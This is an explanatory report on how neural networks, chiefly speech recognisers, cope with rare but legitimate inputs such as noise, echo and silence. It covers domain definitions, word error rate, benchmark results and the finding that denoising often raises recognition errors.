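# In-domain robustness of neural networks: outliers, noise and rare events within the intended domain of use

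## What in-domain robustness asks of a system

In-domain robustness is a neural network's ability to cope with unusual inputs that still belong to its intended task. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Nobody has to write a rule for each situation, which is the method's strength, but it also means engineers cannot read the program to find out how it will treat a situation that the examples barely covered. This problem arises wherever people use neural networks for serious work, such as transcribing speech, reading X-rays, forecasting storms and driving cars.

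A dictation program for German-speaking doctors might receive five difficult recordings. One doctor dictates beside a busy road. Another uses the English term "follow-up" in a German sentence. A third stops for twenty seconds to look up a laboratory value and leaves the microphone on. A visiting colleague dictates a whole letter in Portuguese, which the program does not support. The fifth recording contains a faint disturbance computed to make the program write a sentence that no listener can hear.

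The traffic, the English term and the silence are unusual, but they are part of dictation. Doctors will keep producing them and can fairly expect a usable result. The Portuguese letter is an out-of-domain input, and the program should detect that it cannot help. The manipulated file is an attack.

Attacks differ from the other cases in being deliberate, and they need not sound strange. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) separates robustness against deliberately crafted inputs from corruption robustness, which concerns unintended changes to the data such as blur, snow or transmission errors. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, includes both under robustness, on the grounds that crafted inputs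 generally expose weaknesses that matter beyond any attack. That is a reasonable argument, but the two need different evidence, because one can estimate how often traffic noise occurs, whereas an attacker studies the system and picks the most harmful input. This report deals with accidental disturbances.

### The intended domain and its boundary

Poretschkin and colleagues define the application domain as the input data that one can expect during operation and that the application is "meant to process correctly". Writers on driving and aviation usually speak of an operational design domain; this report uses "intended domain" for both terms. An input must meet both conditions of the definition to belong to the domain. Portuguese dictation may well be expected in a hospital with international staff, but it falls outside the domain because nobody means the program to transcribe it. Twenty seconds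 of silence are also expected, and they belong to the domain because the makers intend the program to handle them correctly, even if no brochure mentions this.

Other definitions of robustness leave out the boundary. An ISO draft standard quoted by Wang and colleagues defines robustness as the degree to which an AI system maintains its performance under any circumstances. Taken literally, that includes a microphone shut in a drawer. The glossary definition in *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), is narrower and covers all foreseeable conditions. These still include the Portuguese letter, for which the system has no level of performance to maintain. Without a stated boundary, it is hard to tell whether a system has failed or someone has misused it.

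Some disturbances have a natural measure that can be used to set the boundary. For background noise it is the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the speech relative to all other sound, in decibels. For pedestrian detection it might be the share of a person's body that a parked car hides. The Fraunhofer catalogue allows makers to set different performance targets for different levels of disturbance. To use invented figures, the maker of the dictation program could promise near-normal accuracy down to 10 decibels, lower accuracy down to 5, and nothing below that. Where there is no such measure, as with mixed languages, the maker has to describe the boundary in words. One English term in a German sentence is inside it and a letter wholly in English is outside, but the description also has to settle the case of the doctor who switches languages every second sentence.

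The catalogue requires a system to intercept inputs from outside its domain where they could do serious harm, so a maker gains less than it might seem from drawing the boundary tightly. If a maker declared street noise out of domain, errors on the street would no longer count against the system, but it would have to detect street noise reliably instead of transcribing it, which is also hard. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a home user who talks to a voice assistant in an unexpected language. They argue that conventional monitoring usually cannot detect this, so a detection method has to work at the level of the model, or the assistant may misinterpret the sentence as an instruction to order a product.

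A boundary alone does not tell anyone how often each kind of input occurs. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, a white paper from the Austrian certification company TÜV AUSTRIA and its research partners, therefore define an application domain in three parts. For the dictation program they would come out roughly as follows:

- how the data arise: doctors dictating letters in German, in consulting rooms, corridors and parked cars;
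- the technical conditions: which microphones, which recording quality, which settings;
- the sampling strategy: how an outsider with access to all those recordings would draw independent test cases from them.

An informed person should be able to decide from the description of the situation and the technical conditions whether the program applies to a given recording. The sampling strategy determines the frequencies that any accuracy figure depends on. How to write domain definitions is still unsettled, at least in aviation. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, the European agency has made these definitions central to its planned certification of AI but gives developers no further guidance on how to produce them.

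### Legitimate inputs that training never covered

The training distribution is the collection of inputs a network learned from, together with their frequencies. People easily confuse it with the intended domain, and this causes many problems. If no doctor in the training recordings said "follow-up", the term is missing from the training distribution, but it is still a legitimate input.

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) divides a model's domain into two non-overlapping sets: in-sample data, which the developers used during learning, and out-of-sample data, which they did not use but which the model will have to process in operation. Data outside the domain form a separate set, which the model should never process.

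One worked example is an aircraft at take-off, described by its altitude and its airspeed as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the speed of sound. A component that contains a learned model has to cover speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. If the developers have too little data on take-offs below sea level, they can collect more, or they can restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above and have the surrounding component handle low-lying runways in some other way. They may not keep altitudes down to 1,300 feet below sea level in the model's stated range without enough data to support it.

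The example also contains the opposite mistake. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the operator always intended to fly them, the specification was too narrow. This mistake becomes apparent only in service, when legitimate flights appear to be outside the domain.

Auditors see both confusions in practice. In one of the typical mistakes that Schweighofer and colleagues list, developers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although they intended to sell it across Europe. In another, developers simulated certain operating conditions by applying image filters to ordinary pictures, so neither the training data nor the tests included the real conditions. The white paper gives no counts of how often such mistakes occur.

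Better sampling helps, but even a representative data set can miss rare events. EASA calls a data set representative when its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in actual use. A representative set of 5,000 recordings will usually contain no instance of something that happens once in 10,000. Developers therefore sometimes distort the frequencies on purpose. The Fraunhofer catalogue mentions a collision detector trained on far more near-collisions than occur in ordinary traffic, so that it performs better in rare but critical situations. This changes the training distribution but not the intended domain.

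### Outlier, edge case, corner case, novelty

The vocabulary for unusual data is a muddle, and the same word can put an input on opposite sides of the boundary. Kaakai and colleagues offer the most careful set of terms. Nominal data lie in the interior of the domain. An outlier lies outside it. An edge case sits on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its permitted extreme: take-off at sea level and Mach 0.1, for a model whose lowest altitude is sea level. A corner case combines extremes. Some combinations are feasible and belong to the domain, while others are infeasible, such as a standing start at 15,000 feet, where no airport has a runway. (Their written definition requires only "at least one" extreme value, which would turn every edge case into a corner case as well. Their examples, and their remark that the categories do not overlap, point to two or more.)

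Two further categories cover errors that are hard to see. An inlier is a data point that lands in the interior of the domain through a processing mistake, for instance when an altitude of 20,000 feet is recorded as 2,000. A novelty looks normal on every parameter in the specification but should have been excluded because of a parameter the specification lacks, which in the flight example is air temperature. In warmer air, the same two readings correspond to a different situation than they did in training, but the model still responds as if the training conditions held. The authors point out that if the system could detect a novelty while running, the missing parameter would already be in the specification.

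Other writers use the words differently. Workshop slides from Connected Automated Driving (2021), a European platform for research on self-driving vehicles, list several of these other meanings.

| Term | In Kaakai and colleagues | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier | Outside the domain | An abnormal distance from the other values in a sample; the analyst decides what counts as abnormal (US standards institute NIST, on the slides of Connected Automated Driving) |
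| Edge case | On the boundary, one parameter at its extreme | A near-synonym of "outlier" or "rarity" in dictionaries (Connected Automated Driving) |
| Corner case | Several parameters at their extremes; inside the domain if feasible, outside if not | Difficult or very rare data that the system should still process correctly (Poretschkin and colleagues); a problem outside normal operating parameters (Connected Automated Driving) |
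| Novelty | Inside by the stated parameters, but only because one is missing | In statistics, often simply an outlier |

"Corner case" is the least consistently defined of these terms. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a ball rolling onto the road from behind a parked car. No parameter need be extreme, since the light can be good, the speed moderate and the road dry. But the scene is rare, and a randomly selected data set would probably not contain it. The slides use the engineering sense, in which a corner case lies outside normal operation. Kaakai and colleagues warn that their "edge case" differs from the one in UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products.

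Sources also disagree on what "out-of-distribution" means. The Fraunhofer catalogue uses it only for data outside the application domain. Wang and colleagues report that many studies apply it to robustness against abnormal inputs in general, which would include the doctor by the roadside. EASA groups edge cases, corner cases, out-of-distribution cases and adversarial cases together as adverse conditions.

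These definitions matter because teams use them to decide which data to remove. Kaakai and colleagues require developers to exclude outliers from training, which is sensible under their definition. But a team that applies the statistical definition instead will remove the loudest street recordings and the longest pauses, which are the examples the network could have learned from to handle such inputs. From here on, "outlier" means an input that is far from most others but still inside the intended domain, and "rare event" means a legitimate situation that seldom occurs in use.

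### Acceptable failure and the confident wrong answer

The best outcome for an input inside the domain is a correct answer. On the noisy street, that is the same text the system would have produced in a quiet room, and for the twenty seconds of silence, it is no text.

Noise can remove information that a speech recogniser needs. If a passing lorry covers the syllable that separates "fifteen" from "fifty", and nothing else in the sentence indicates the number, no listener or machine can recover it. Accuracy may fall in such cases, but only by as much as the missing information explains. Wang and colleagues cite a definition that measures robustness as the difference between a system's correctness with and without a disturbance. This measure doesn't separate unavoidable errors from avoidable ones, and it rates a recogniser that gets half the words wrong both in a quiet room and on the street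 as perfectly robust. It is fairer to compare the system with a careful human listener who hears the same recording, because if the listener understands a sentence that the system gets wrong, noise alone doesn't explain the error.

EASA describes a related property, the stability of a model. If two inputs x and x′ differ by less than some small δ, the outputs f(x) and f(x′) should differ by less than some small ε. Stability is useful against hiss and hum, but it isn't enough. A stable model can give the same wrong output for similar inputs, and some small differences in sound, such as that between "can" and "can't", should change the output a great deal.

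Declining to answer, or abstention, can also be acceptable. The dictation program might leave a visible gap and attach the few seconds of audio so that the doctor can fill in the word. How well this works depends on the fallback, which is whatever the wider system does next. In this case, somebody has to see the gap and be able to fill it. The Fraunhofer catalogue describes an automated fallback in which a driving system estimates that a pedestrian is moving at 35 km/h, a monitor flags the figure as dubious, and a redundant unit checks it. A program that leaves a gap at every technical term avoids errors on those terms but saves no time, so the abstention rate should be reported with the error rate. Schweighofer and colleagues found that some teams do not log when their fallback is activated, so those teams cannot know their abstention rate.

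Fraunhofer IKS, a sister institute that works on safety-critical software, uses "robustness" for acceptable performance despite noisy inputs and "resilience" for the ability to degrade gracefully. In-domain robustness, as used here, includes both.

The unacceptable outcome is a wrong answer that looks exactly like a right one. Poretschkin and colleagues ask assessors to consider two bad outputs from a program that outlines regions on a CT scan. In one, every outline is distorted and only loosely matches the image. In the other, the outlines are clean but a tumour is missing. The first looks worse, but a radiologist would presumably distrust it at once. Nothing in the second would alert the radiologist, so a fallback that depends on somebody noticing a problem would never start.

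### How a recogniser fills in what it cannot hear

Speech recognition shows how such answers come about. In one common design, the program cuts the recording into overlapping frames of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each contains at each frequency. One part of the network, the encoder, turns these measurements into a numerical summary of the sound. Another part, the decoder, produces the text piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every candidate in its vocabulary, using the encoder's summary and the text so far. Training on a great deal of transcribed speech has made some continuations of that text far more probable than others. Clear sound usually outweighs these learned patterns, but faint or masked sound fits many candidates about equally well, so the learned patterns determine which one is chosen.

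Older speech recognisers used separate models to score the sound and the expected wording, then multiplied the scores, which is still a fair approximation of what a single network does. Suppose a doctor says "stent", and the program, which learned mostly from everyday speech, rates "tent" as twenty times as likely before hearing the word. In a quiet room, the sound favours "stent" by 100 to 1. The combined odds are 100 to 20, or 5 to 1 for "stent", a probability of about 83%. On the street, traffic noise masks the initial "s", and the sound favours "stent" by only 2 to 1. The combined odds are then 20 to 2, or 10 to 1 for "tent", a probability of about 91%. The program is more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general enough to worry about. In complete silence, the sound favours neither word, so the output depends only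 on the program's prior expectations unless the network has learned to recognise silence.

### Word error rate

The standard measure for comparing speech recognisers is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose a doctor says "please do not remove the stent today" and the program writes "please do remove the tent later today". The program has deleted "not", substituted "tent" for "stent" and inserted "later". That is three errors in seven spoken words, a WER of about 43%.

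WER counts all three errors equally, even though the inserted "later" is a nuisance and the missing "not" reverses a medical instruction. Insertions can push WER above 100%, and it is undefined for a recording in which nobody speaks, because it divides by the number of spoken words. Text that a program invents during a pause therefore counts only if the tester scores the pause as part of a longer recording, where a few extra words among thousands may barely change the rate.

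### Why an average hides rare failures

The same thing happens on a larger scale when a single figure covers all of a system's inputs. In machine learning the usual overall figure is the risk, which Schweighofer and colleagues define as the expected loss over the data distribution:

R(f) = ∫ p(x) ∫ L(f(x), y) p(y | x) dy dx

Here f(x) is the system's output for an input x, y is the correct answer, L is the penalty for the difference between them, and p(x) is how often the input occurs. Group the inputs into slices, that is, named parts of the data such as quiet recordings and loud ones, and the integral becomes a plain sum:

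R = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + … + pₖeₖ

Each slice contributes its frequency p times its own average error e. (If the error is WER, the frequency has to be the slice's share of all spoken words, not of all recordings.)

Suppose 99% of the inputs are ordinary, with an error of 4%, and 1% come from a noisy street, with an error of 60%. The overall error is 0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 60% = 3.96% + 0.60% = 4.56%. The developers then release a new version that lowers the error on ordinary inputs to 3% but fails on every input from the street. Measured by overall error, the new version is better, because the error falls to 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 100% = 2.97% + 1.00% = 3.97%.

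A slice that makes up 1% of the inputs can add at most one percentage point to the average error, however badly the system handles it. If error on the street rises from 60% to 100%, the average rises by 0.4 points, and an improvement of just over 0.4 points on the ordinary inputs fully offsets that. A team that tunes its system on the average alone will accept this trade whenever it comes up, quite possibly without knowing it.

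The white paper from TÜV AUSTRIA gives an industrial example in which a system inspects painted metal parts for scratches, and 80% of the parts are blue and 20% are red. The system could score 80% on a random sample by getting every blue part right and every red part wrong. If the tester draws equal numbers of each colour instead, a score of 80% implies at least 60% accuracy on the red parts. Equal weights would also reverse the verdict on the dictation program, whose average error would rise from 32% to 51.5% with the new version. But Schweighofer and colleagues concede that where the red parts are very rare, or where there are many classes, it may make little sense for each class to count equally. The doctor also can't use an equally weighted figure to estimate how many errors to expect in an ordinary week. It is better to publish the error for each slice next to the average, and to set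 a minimum accuracy for each slice that matters, in proportion to the harm a failure there would do.

Teams do not always act on the slice results they have. One typical mistake on the auditors' list occurs when an analysis of edge cases points to systematic shortcomings but developers ignore it because overall performance looks good enough. Teams also have to think of a slice before they can score it. Noise is an obvious candidate, English terms perhaps less so, and English terms in noise even less. If each feature occurs independently in 1% of recordings, a test set of 2,000 recordings will contain about twenty with each feature and usually none with both.

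## Speech recognition in noise and on poor recordings

Researchers have studied noise for longer than any other difficulty in speech recognition. But the word covers several kinds of damage to the signal, and a recogniser that copes well with one may fail on another.

### What damages a recording

Passing cars add noise to every frame of the roadside dictation. The noise covers the quietest parts of speech first, mostly consonants such as "s", "f" and "t", while the louder vowels remain audible. A second voice usually causes more errors than an engine of the same loudness, because it occupies the same frequencies as the doctor's voice and contains words that the program may transcribe by mistake.

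Indoors, the microphone picks up each sound directly and then again as it bounces off walls and furniture. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a test of recognisers on distant speech, describes how these echoes smear the details of speech over hundreds of milliseconds, so the end of one sound runs into the next. Echoes and background noise both cause more trouble as the speaker moves away from the microphone, because the direct sound weakens while they stay about as loud.

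Other damage comes from the equipment. If a sound is louder than the microphone can represent, the recording cuts off the peaks of the wave. This clipping also creates new frequencies that cover quieter sounds. A traditional telephone line carries only frequencies between roughly 300 and 3,400 hertz, whereas most of the energy in consonants lies between 2,000 and 8,000 hertz, according to Saini and colleagues. The line therefore loses much of the "s" in "stent". Human listeners depend on these frequencies too. *How Private is Low-Frequency Speech Audio in the Wild?* (2024) describes a listening test with much narrower bands, where intelligibility scores rose with the sampling rate, which sets the highest frequency a recording can contain. Lossy compression saves data by storing a simplified version of the sound, and at low data rates it blurs the fine detail of consonants. If a packet is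 lost in transmission, all the sound in that fraction of a second is lost with it.

### Signal-to-noise ratio and artificial noise

The exact formula for the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) uses average power:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(P_speech / P_noise) decibels

At 10 decibels (dB) the speech has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech.

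Recordings from real streets are expensive to transcribe, and nobody can say exactly how much noise they contain. Researchers therefore usually start with a clean recording whose text they know and add the damage themselves:

1. They choose a room and obtain its impulse response, which is the sound a microphone in that room picks up after a single sharp click.
2. They convolve the speech with this response. Each sample of the speech sets off its own scaled copy of the response, and all the copies add up. If the speech consists of the two samples 1 and 0.5, and the response is 1, 0, 0.4 (the direct sound and one echo two samples later), the result is 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2.
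3. They multiply a noise recording by a factor g that produces the desired SNR, and add it to the speech.

The factor is

g = √(P_speech / P_noise) · 10^(−SNR/20)

If the speech and the noise start with equal power and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 5 dB, the square root is 1 and g = 10^(−0.25) ≈ 0.56. Power is proportional to the square of amplitude, so scaling the noise by g reduces its power to 0.56² ≈ 0.32 of the original. The speech is then about 3.16 times as powerful as the noise, which is 5 dB.

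The measured signal-to-noise ratio also depends on which part of the recording the tester measures, and at what stage. If half of a recording is pauses, averaging the speech power over the whole file halves it, so the same mixture comes out at 2 dB instead of 5. Saini and colleagues avoid this by measuring speech power only while the person is speaking. They also measure after adding room echo, which changes the ratio. A maker who promises good accuracy "down to 10 dB" should therefore state how to measure the 10 dB.

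### From CHiME to Whisper

The CHiME challenges, a series of public competitions, gave researchers shared recordings of speech in everyday noise. For the fourth challenge, people read newspaper sentences to a tablet computer with several microphones in places such as buses and cafés. According to *Building state-of-the-art distant speech recognition using the CHiME-4 challenge* (2018), the series showed that beamforming is effective. A beamformer combines the signals from several microphones so that sound from the speaker's direction adds up and other sound partly cancels. According to the same paper, the top entries combined so many systems that other groups struggled to reproduce them. The fifth and sixth challenges used recordings of real dinner parties, with several people talking at once.

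Most speech recognisers of that period worked well only on the kind of speech they were trained on. Language Log's *AI is brittle* discusses a 2019 experiment in which Google engineers trained a recogniser on 60,000 hours of spoken search queries. The recogniser's word error rate was 4.9% on other search queries and 69.1% on YouTube videos.

OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts collected from the internet. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, compared it with fourteen other models on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, after adding either white noise or the chatter of a pub. With almost no noise (a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 dB), many of the others did better than Whisper, which is not surprising because twelve of the fourteen had trained on LibriSpeech. When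 pub noise brought the ratio below 10 dB, all fourteen did worse than Whisper.

Their comparison on real recordings is more informative. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0, an earlier model from Facebook, both had a WER of 2.7% on the clean audiobooks, but on the CHiME-6 dinner parties Whisper's WER was 25.5% and wav2vec 2.0's was 65.8%. One could not have predicted this difference from the audiobook scores. On the AMI collection of meetings, Whisper's WER rose from 16.9% with headset microphones to 36.4% with a single distant microphone.

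### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) combines 114 perturbations in one benchmark, including environmental noise at 10 to 40 dB, echo, filtering, resampling, and changes in volume, speed and pitch. It also contains accented speech, computer-generated speech, recordings of real meetings and dinner parties, and deliberate attacks, which are scored separately.

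The basic measure is WER degradation, the WER on damaged speech minus the WER on clean speech. To average over different kinds of damage, Shah and colleagues divide each result by an estimate of how much the damage lowered the audio quality. The estimate comes from programs that predict human quality ratings. Errors on mildly damaged audio therefore count for more than errors on badly damaged audio.

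On this normalised measure, Whisper's large model had the best average for English, at 13.0. Canary, a newer recogniser from NVIDIA, came fifth at 17.5, even though it led the public Open ASR Leaderboard, where Whisper was tenth. Canary had particular trouble with echo and changes of speed and pitch.

The ranking needs some care because degradation is measured from each model's own clean score, and Whisper's was worse than Canary's, at 8.0% against 6.0%. The average also includes conditions that a given user may never meet. On filtering, resampling and volume changes, a version of NVIDIA's Parakeet did better than Whisper's large model, with 8.7 against 12.7. For a program that receives dictation from a variety of cheap microphones, those results may well matter more than the average. The environmental noise stops at 10 dB, so the benchmark is of little use for predicting how a model will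 perform beside a busy road.

### How current recognisers perform

The test by Saini and colleagues, published in September 2026, covers noisier conditions. Fifteen people read English sentences in an echo-free chamber, and the researchers then simulated how these recordings would sound in 14 furnished rooms with one or two sources of noise. Every condition uses the same speakers and sentences, so differences in WER between conditions come from the acoustics. The results for the fifteen leading systems were as follows.

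| Condition | Mean WER | Best system | Worst system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close microphone, no echo or noise | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| Room, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The best and worst systems are less than two points apart on clean speech and almost 29 points apart in the noisiest rooms. If the speaker walks around, the mean WER rises by another one to three points. Most of the authors work for Treble, a company that makes acoustic simulation software, so they have an interest in showing that simulated rooms make a good test, but no obvious reason to exaggerate the recognisers' errors.

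The kind of noise matters as much as its level. *Oído* (2026) describes small recognisers that run on a five-dollar chip. At 5 dB, car noise raised their WER by less than 0.3 points, kitchen and living-room noise by about 1 to 2 points, and cafeteria noise, which contains other people's speech, by 4.7 to 6.0 points. The maker of the dictation program would therefore have to specify the kind of noise, such as traffic or conversation, as well as a boundary in decibels.

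Noise can also change which of two systems is more accurate. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) tested systems on judging whether spoken film reviews were positive or negative. On clean speech, Google's Gemini, which processes audio directly, was 2.0 points more accurate than a system that transcribed the audio with Whisper and passed the text to a language model. With many voices in the background at a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, Gemini was 5.6 points less accurate than the Whisper-based system.

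Some models fail abruptly rather than gradually as noise increases. *RSA-Bench* (2026) adds sources of noise to speech one at a time. In one scene, the error rate of Qwen3-Omni, a model from Alibaba, rose from 1.7% without noise to 5.7% with one source, 48% with two and 557% with four. An error rate that high means the model produced several times as many words as were spoken. Whisper also outputs extra words during silence.

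### Comparison with human listeners

de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe speech mixed with noise at −2.5 to 10 dB. The participants could pause and replay the recordings. They got 85.6% of the words right, by a measure that also subtracts points for inserted words. Parakeet reached 95.0% and a fast version of Whisper's large model 94.1%. The older QuartzNet, a compact model from NVIDIA, managed only 58.2%. On clean speech, the listeners scored 95.1%.

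The result is striking, but it rests on 30 recordings, and each person transcribed only three in each condition. The recordings lasted about 11 seconds and contained several loosely connected sentences, so some of the listeners' mistakes were presumably failures of memory. The researchers set every negative score to zero before averaging. Whisper sometimes repeated itself in a loop, and its lowest score on a single file in their larger set of recordings was −2,061%. Setting negative scores to zero makes the averages readable, but it hides the failures that a doctor would most want to know about. The averages also don't show whether the recognisers failed on sentences that most listeners understood.

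Radford and colleagues had earlier compared Whisper with professional transcribers on 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings. The human services' error rates were a fraction of a percentage point lower than Whisper's. One service in which people worked with computer assistance had an error rate 1.15 points lower than Whisper's.

The listening experiment, with 5% error, used speech from close microphones with noise mixed in, whereas the simulated rooms, with 41% error, added echo and an average distance of about four metres. Strong accents are not a good explanation for the gap. Although 13 of the 15 speakers in the room test were not native speakers of English, the recognisers made few errors on the same people at close range. Moderate noise alone no longer causes the best recognisers many errors, but the combination of distance, echo and noise remains difficult. *Towards Quantifying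 Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) likewise reports that random noise at 10 dB has little effect on overall WER.

### Training on noise

The simplest remedy is to add noisy speech to the training data. For each clean recording, developers pick a noise and an SNR at random, mix the noise into the recording at that SNR using the recipe above, and keep the original transcript. This trains the network to produce the same text with and without the noise.

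Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, measured how adding noise to training recordings affects models that recognise single words such as "yes" or "seven". They mixed in vehicle sounds and gunshots at −5 to 25 dB. On test recordings with the same noises at 5 dB, the lowest error rate of any model fell from 13.2% to 4.8%. With noises from an unrelated collection, it fell from 12.5% to 6.1%, so the improvement extended beyond the particular sounds used in training.

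However, on words from volunteers in a different speech collection, recorded without added noise, the best error rate rose from 2.8% to 5.4%. This increase disappeared when the models used features from HuBERT, a much larger network already trained on a great deal of speech, but using HuBERT required considerable computation.

Training on noise can make a model worse at recognizing clean speech, and this seems most visible in small models. *ASR Under Noise* (2025) compares two versions of the smallest Whisper model, both trained further on Javanese, one with noise and one without. Training with noise lowered the WER at 0 dB from 101% to 91%, but raised it on clean speech from 60% to 65%. The two versions performed equally well somewhere between 5 and 10 dB, though both made too many errors to be of much use for dictation. A developer who trains on noise therefore needs to know how often noise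 occurs in the intended domain.

### Larger and more varied data

Whisper's developers relied mainly on quantity and variety. To see how much the quantity mattered, Radford and colleagues trained a medium-sized model on fractions of the data and averaged its WER over twelve English test sets:

| Hours of training data | WER |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% |

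Most of the gain came early. The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 and lowered the error by a single point.

Shah and colleagues compared many models and found that larger ones tended to be more robust, while the number of training hours made little difference. The two findings are compatible if an hour of varied audio helps far more than another hour of the same kind. wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT were trained on up to 60,000 hours of speech and still did poorly on accents, echo and conversation. The Google recogniser that failed on YouTube videos was also trained on 60,000 hours, all search queries. It improved when the engineers trained it on 288,000 hours from several sources, but according to Language Log its WER on call-centre recordings was still about 35%.

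Whisper, a robust recogniser, appears to transcribe speech without filtering out the noise inside the network. *Whisper-AT* (2023) found that the model's internal representation contains so much information about background sounds that a small addition to the model can identify them. This may help to explain why cleaning up the audio beforehand so often makes recognition worse.

### Denoising before recognition

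A denoiser, or speech enhancement system, is meant to remove noise from the audio before it reaches the recogniser. In many denoisers, a neural network estimates how much of the energy at each frequency in each frame of the recording is speech. These estimates form a mask, which the denoiser uses to turn down the parts that seem to contain noise. It then converts the result back into sound.

In *When De-noising Hurts*, Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) tested such a denoiser, MetricGAN+, on medical speech. Employees of EkaCare, an Indian health software company, acted out 500 consultations, and the researchers added hospital sounds, short bursts of noise or Gaussian noise to the recordings. Four recognisers transcribed every recording with and without denoising. The error rates below treat spellings such as "5mg" and "five mg" as the same.

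| Recogniser | Hospital noise at 10 dB | The same, denoised | Strongest hiss | The same, denoised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% | 16.2% | 51.1% |
| Parakeet | 10.9% | 16.8% | 15.6% | 27.5% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3% | 12.3% | 11.2% | 57.8% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% | 7.7% | 22.5% |

Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by a median of 3.3 points, even on the original recordings with no added noise. Chondhekar and colleagues used only one denoiser and artificial noise. Parrotlet-a is EkaCare's own product, so its lead over the other recognisers deserves some caution, but the finding that denoising did harm does not depend on that lead because error rates rose for every recogniser.

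The listening experiment tested five other denoisers, with much the same result for modern recognisers. Parakeet got 95.0% of the words right in the noisy recordings and at most 89.8% after denoising. The human listeners also did worse, falling from 85.6% to 81.2% with the best denoiser. QuartzNet, by contrast, improved from 58.2% to 72.7%. de Oliveira and colleagues suggest that the training data for Parakeet and Whisper contained plenty of noise but little speech with the faults that denoisers introduce.

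Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, report similar harm from SAM-Audio, a large sound-separation model. It improved the average signal quality of their English recordings but doubled the WER of Whisper's base model, from 10.5% to 21.7%. Their other figures are less convincing. Whisper's largest model had a WER of 119% on the same recordings before any denoising, far worse than the base model, which suggests a problem with the set-up.

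### Why cleaner audio can be harder to transcribe

Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad Are Artifacts?*, separated a denoiser's mistakes into two parts. The output is

ŝ = s_target + e_noise + e_artif

Here s_target is the speech the denoiser should have recovered. The second term, e_noise, is the part of the error that could be built by adding scaled and slightly delayed copies of the original speech and noise. A real microphone could have picked up something like it. The last term, e_artif, is the remaining error, which consists of sounds the denoiser itself created.

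The researchers had mixed the test recordings themselves, so they had the speech and the noise separately and could vary each kind of error before sending the result to a recogniser. Reducing the artefacts lowered the WER a great deal, while changing the leftover noise made little difference. The recogniser had been trained on speech that contained noise but not these artefacts. *Rethinking Processing Distortions* (2024), a longer analysis, reached the same result.

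A simple remedy is therefore to mix some of the original noisy recording back into the denoised one. This adds speech and noise but no new artefacts, so the artefacts make up a smaller share of the signal. Iwamoto and colleagues found that it gave a lower word error rate than either the noisy or the denoised audio, and that it also helped on real recordings from the third CHiME challenge.

Denoising is still useful in some systems. *Towards Decoupling Frontend Enhancement and Backend Recognition in Monaural Robust ASR* (2024) describes a recogniser trained only on clean speech that works behind a strong denoiser. With a single microphone and no training on CHiME-4, its WER was 3.3% on the simulated CHiME-4 recordings and 4.4% on the real ones. Because such a recogniser has not been trained on noisy speech, it has more to gain from denoising. Developers can also train the recogniser on the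 denoiser's output to accustom it to the artefacts. *Cross-Talk Speech Reduction, by Separation, for Separation* (2026) notes that recognisers without this training often fail to benefit. Results are similar for speech from people with dysarthria, a disorder that makes articulation difficult. In *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025), denoising helped Whisper before it was trained on such speech, but generally brought no further gain afterwards.

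The developers of the dictation program should run the same recordings with and without denoising and compare the errors. They should also check how the audio is processed before it reaches them. Chondhekar and colleagues point out that operating systems often suppress noise by default, so a team may be using a denoiser without having chosen one.

### Simulated and real recordings

Nearly all of these figures come from artificial mixtures of speech and noise, which leave out some real-world effects. For example, people raise their voices in noise, but speech recorded in a quiet studio doesn't change when someone adds traffic noise afterwards.

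The best direct check of simulated echo comes from Saini and colleagues, who measured the impulse responses of a real office, simulated the same office and ran the same speech through both. The mean WER was 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones, and no system differed by more than 2.8 points. This supports simulating echo, at least for that office. The comparison doesn't test the rest of the recipe, since both versions used speech from the echo-free chamber.

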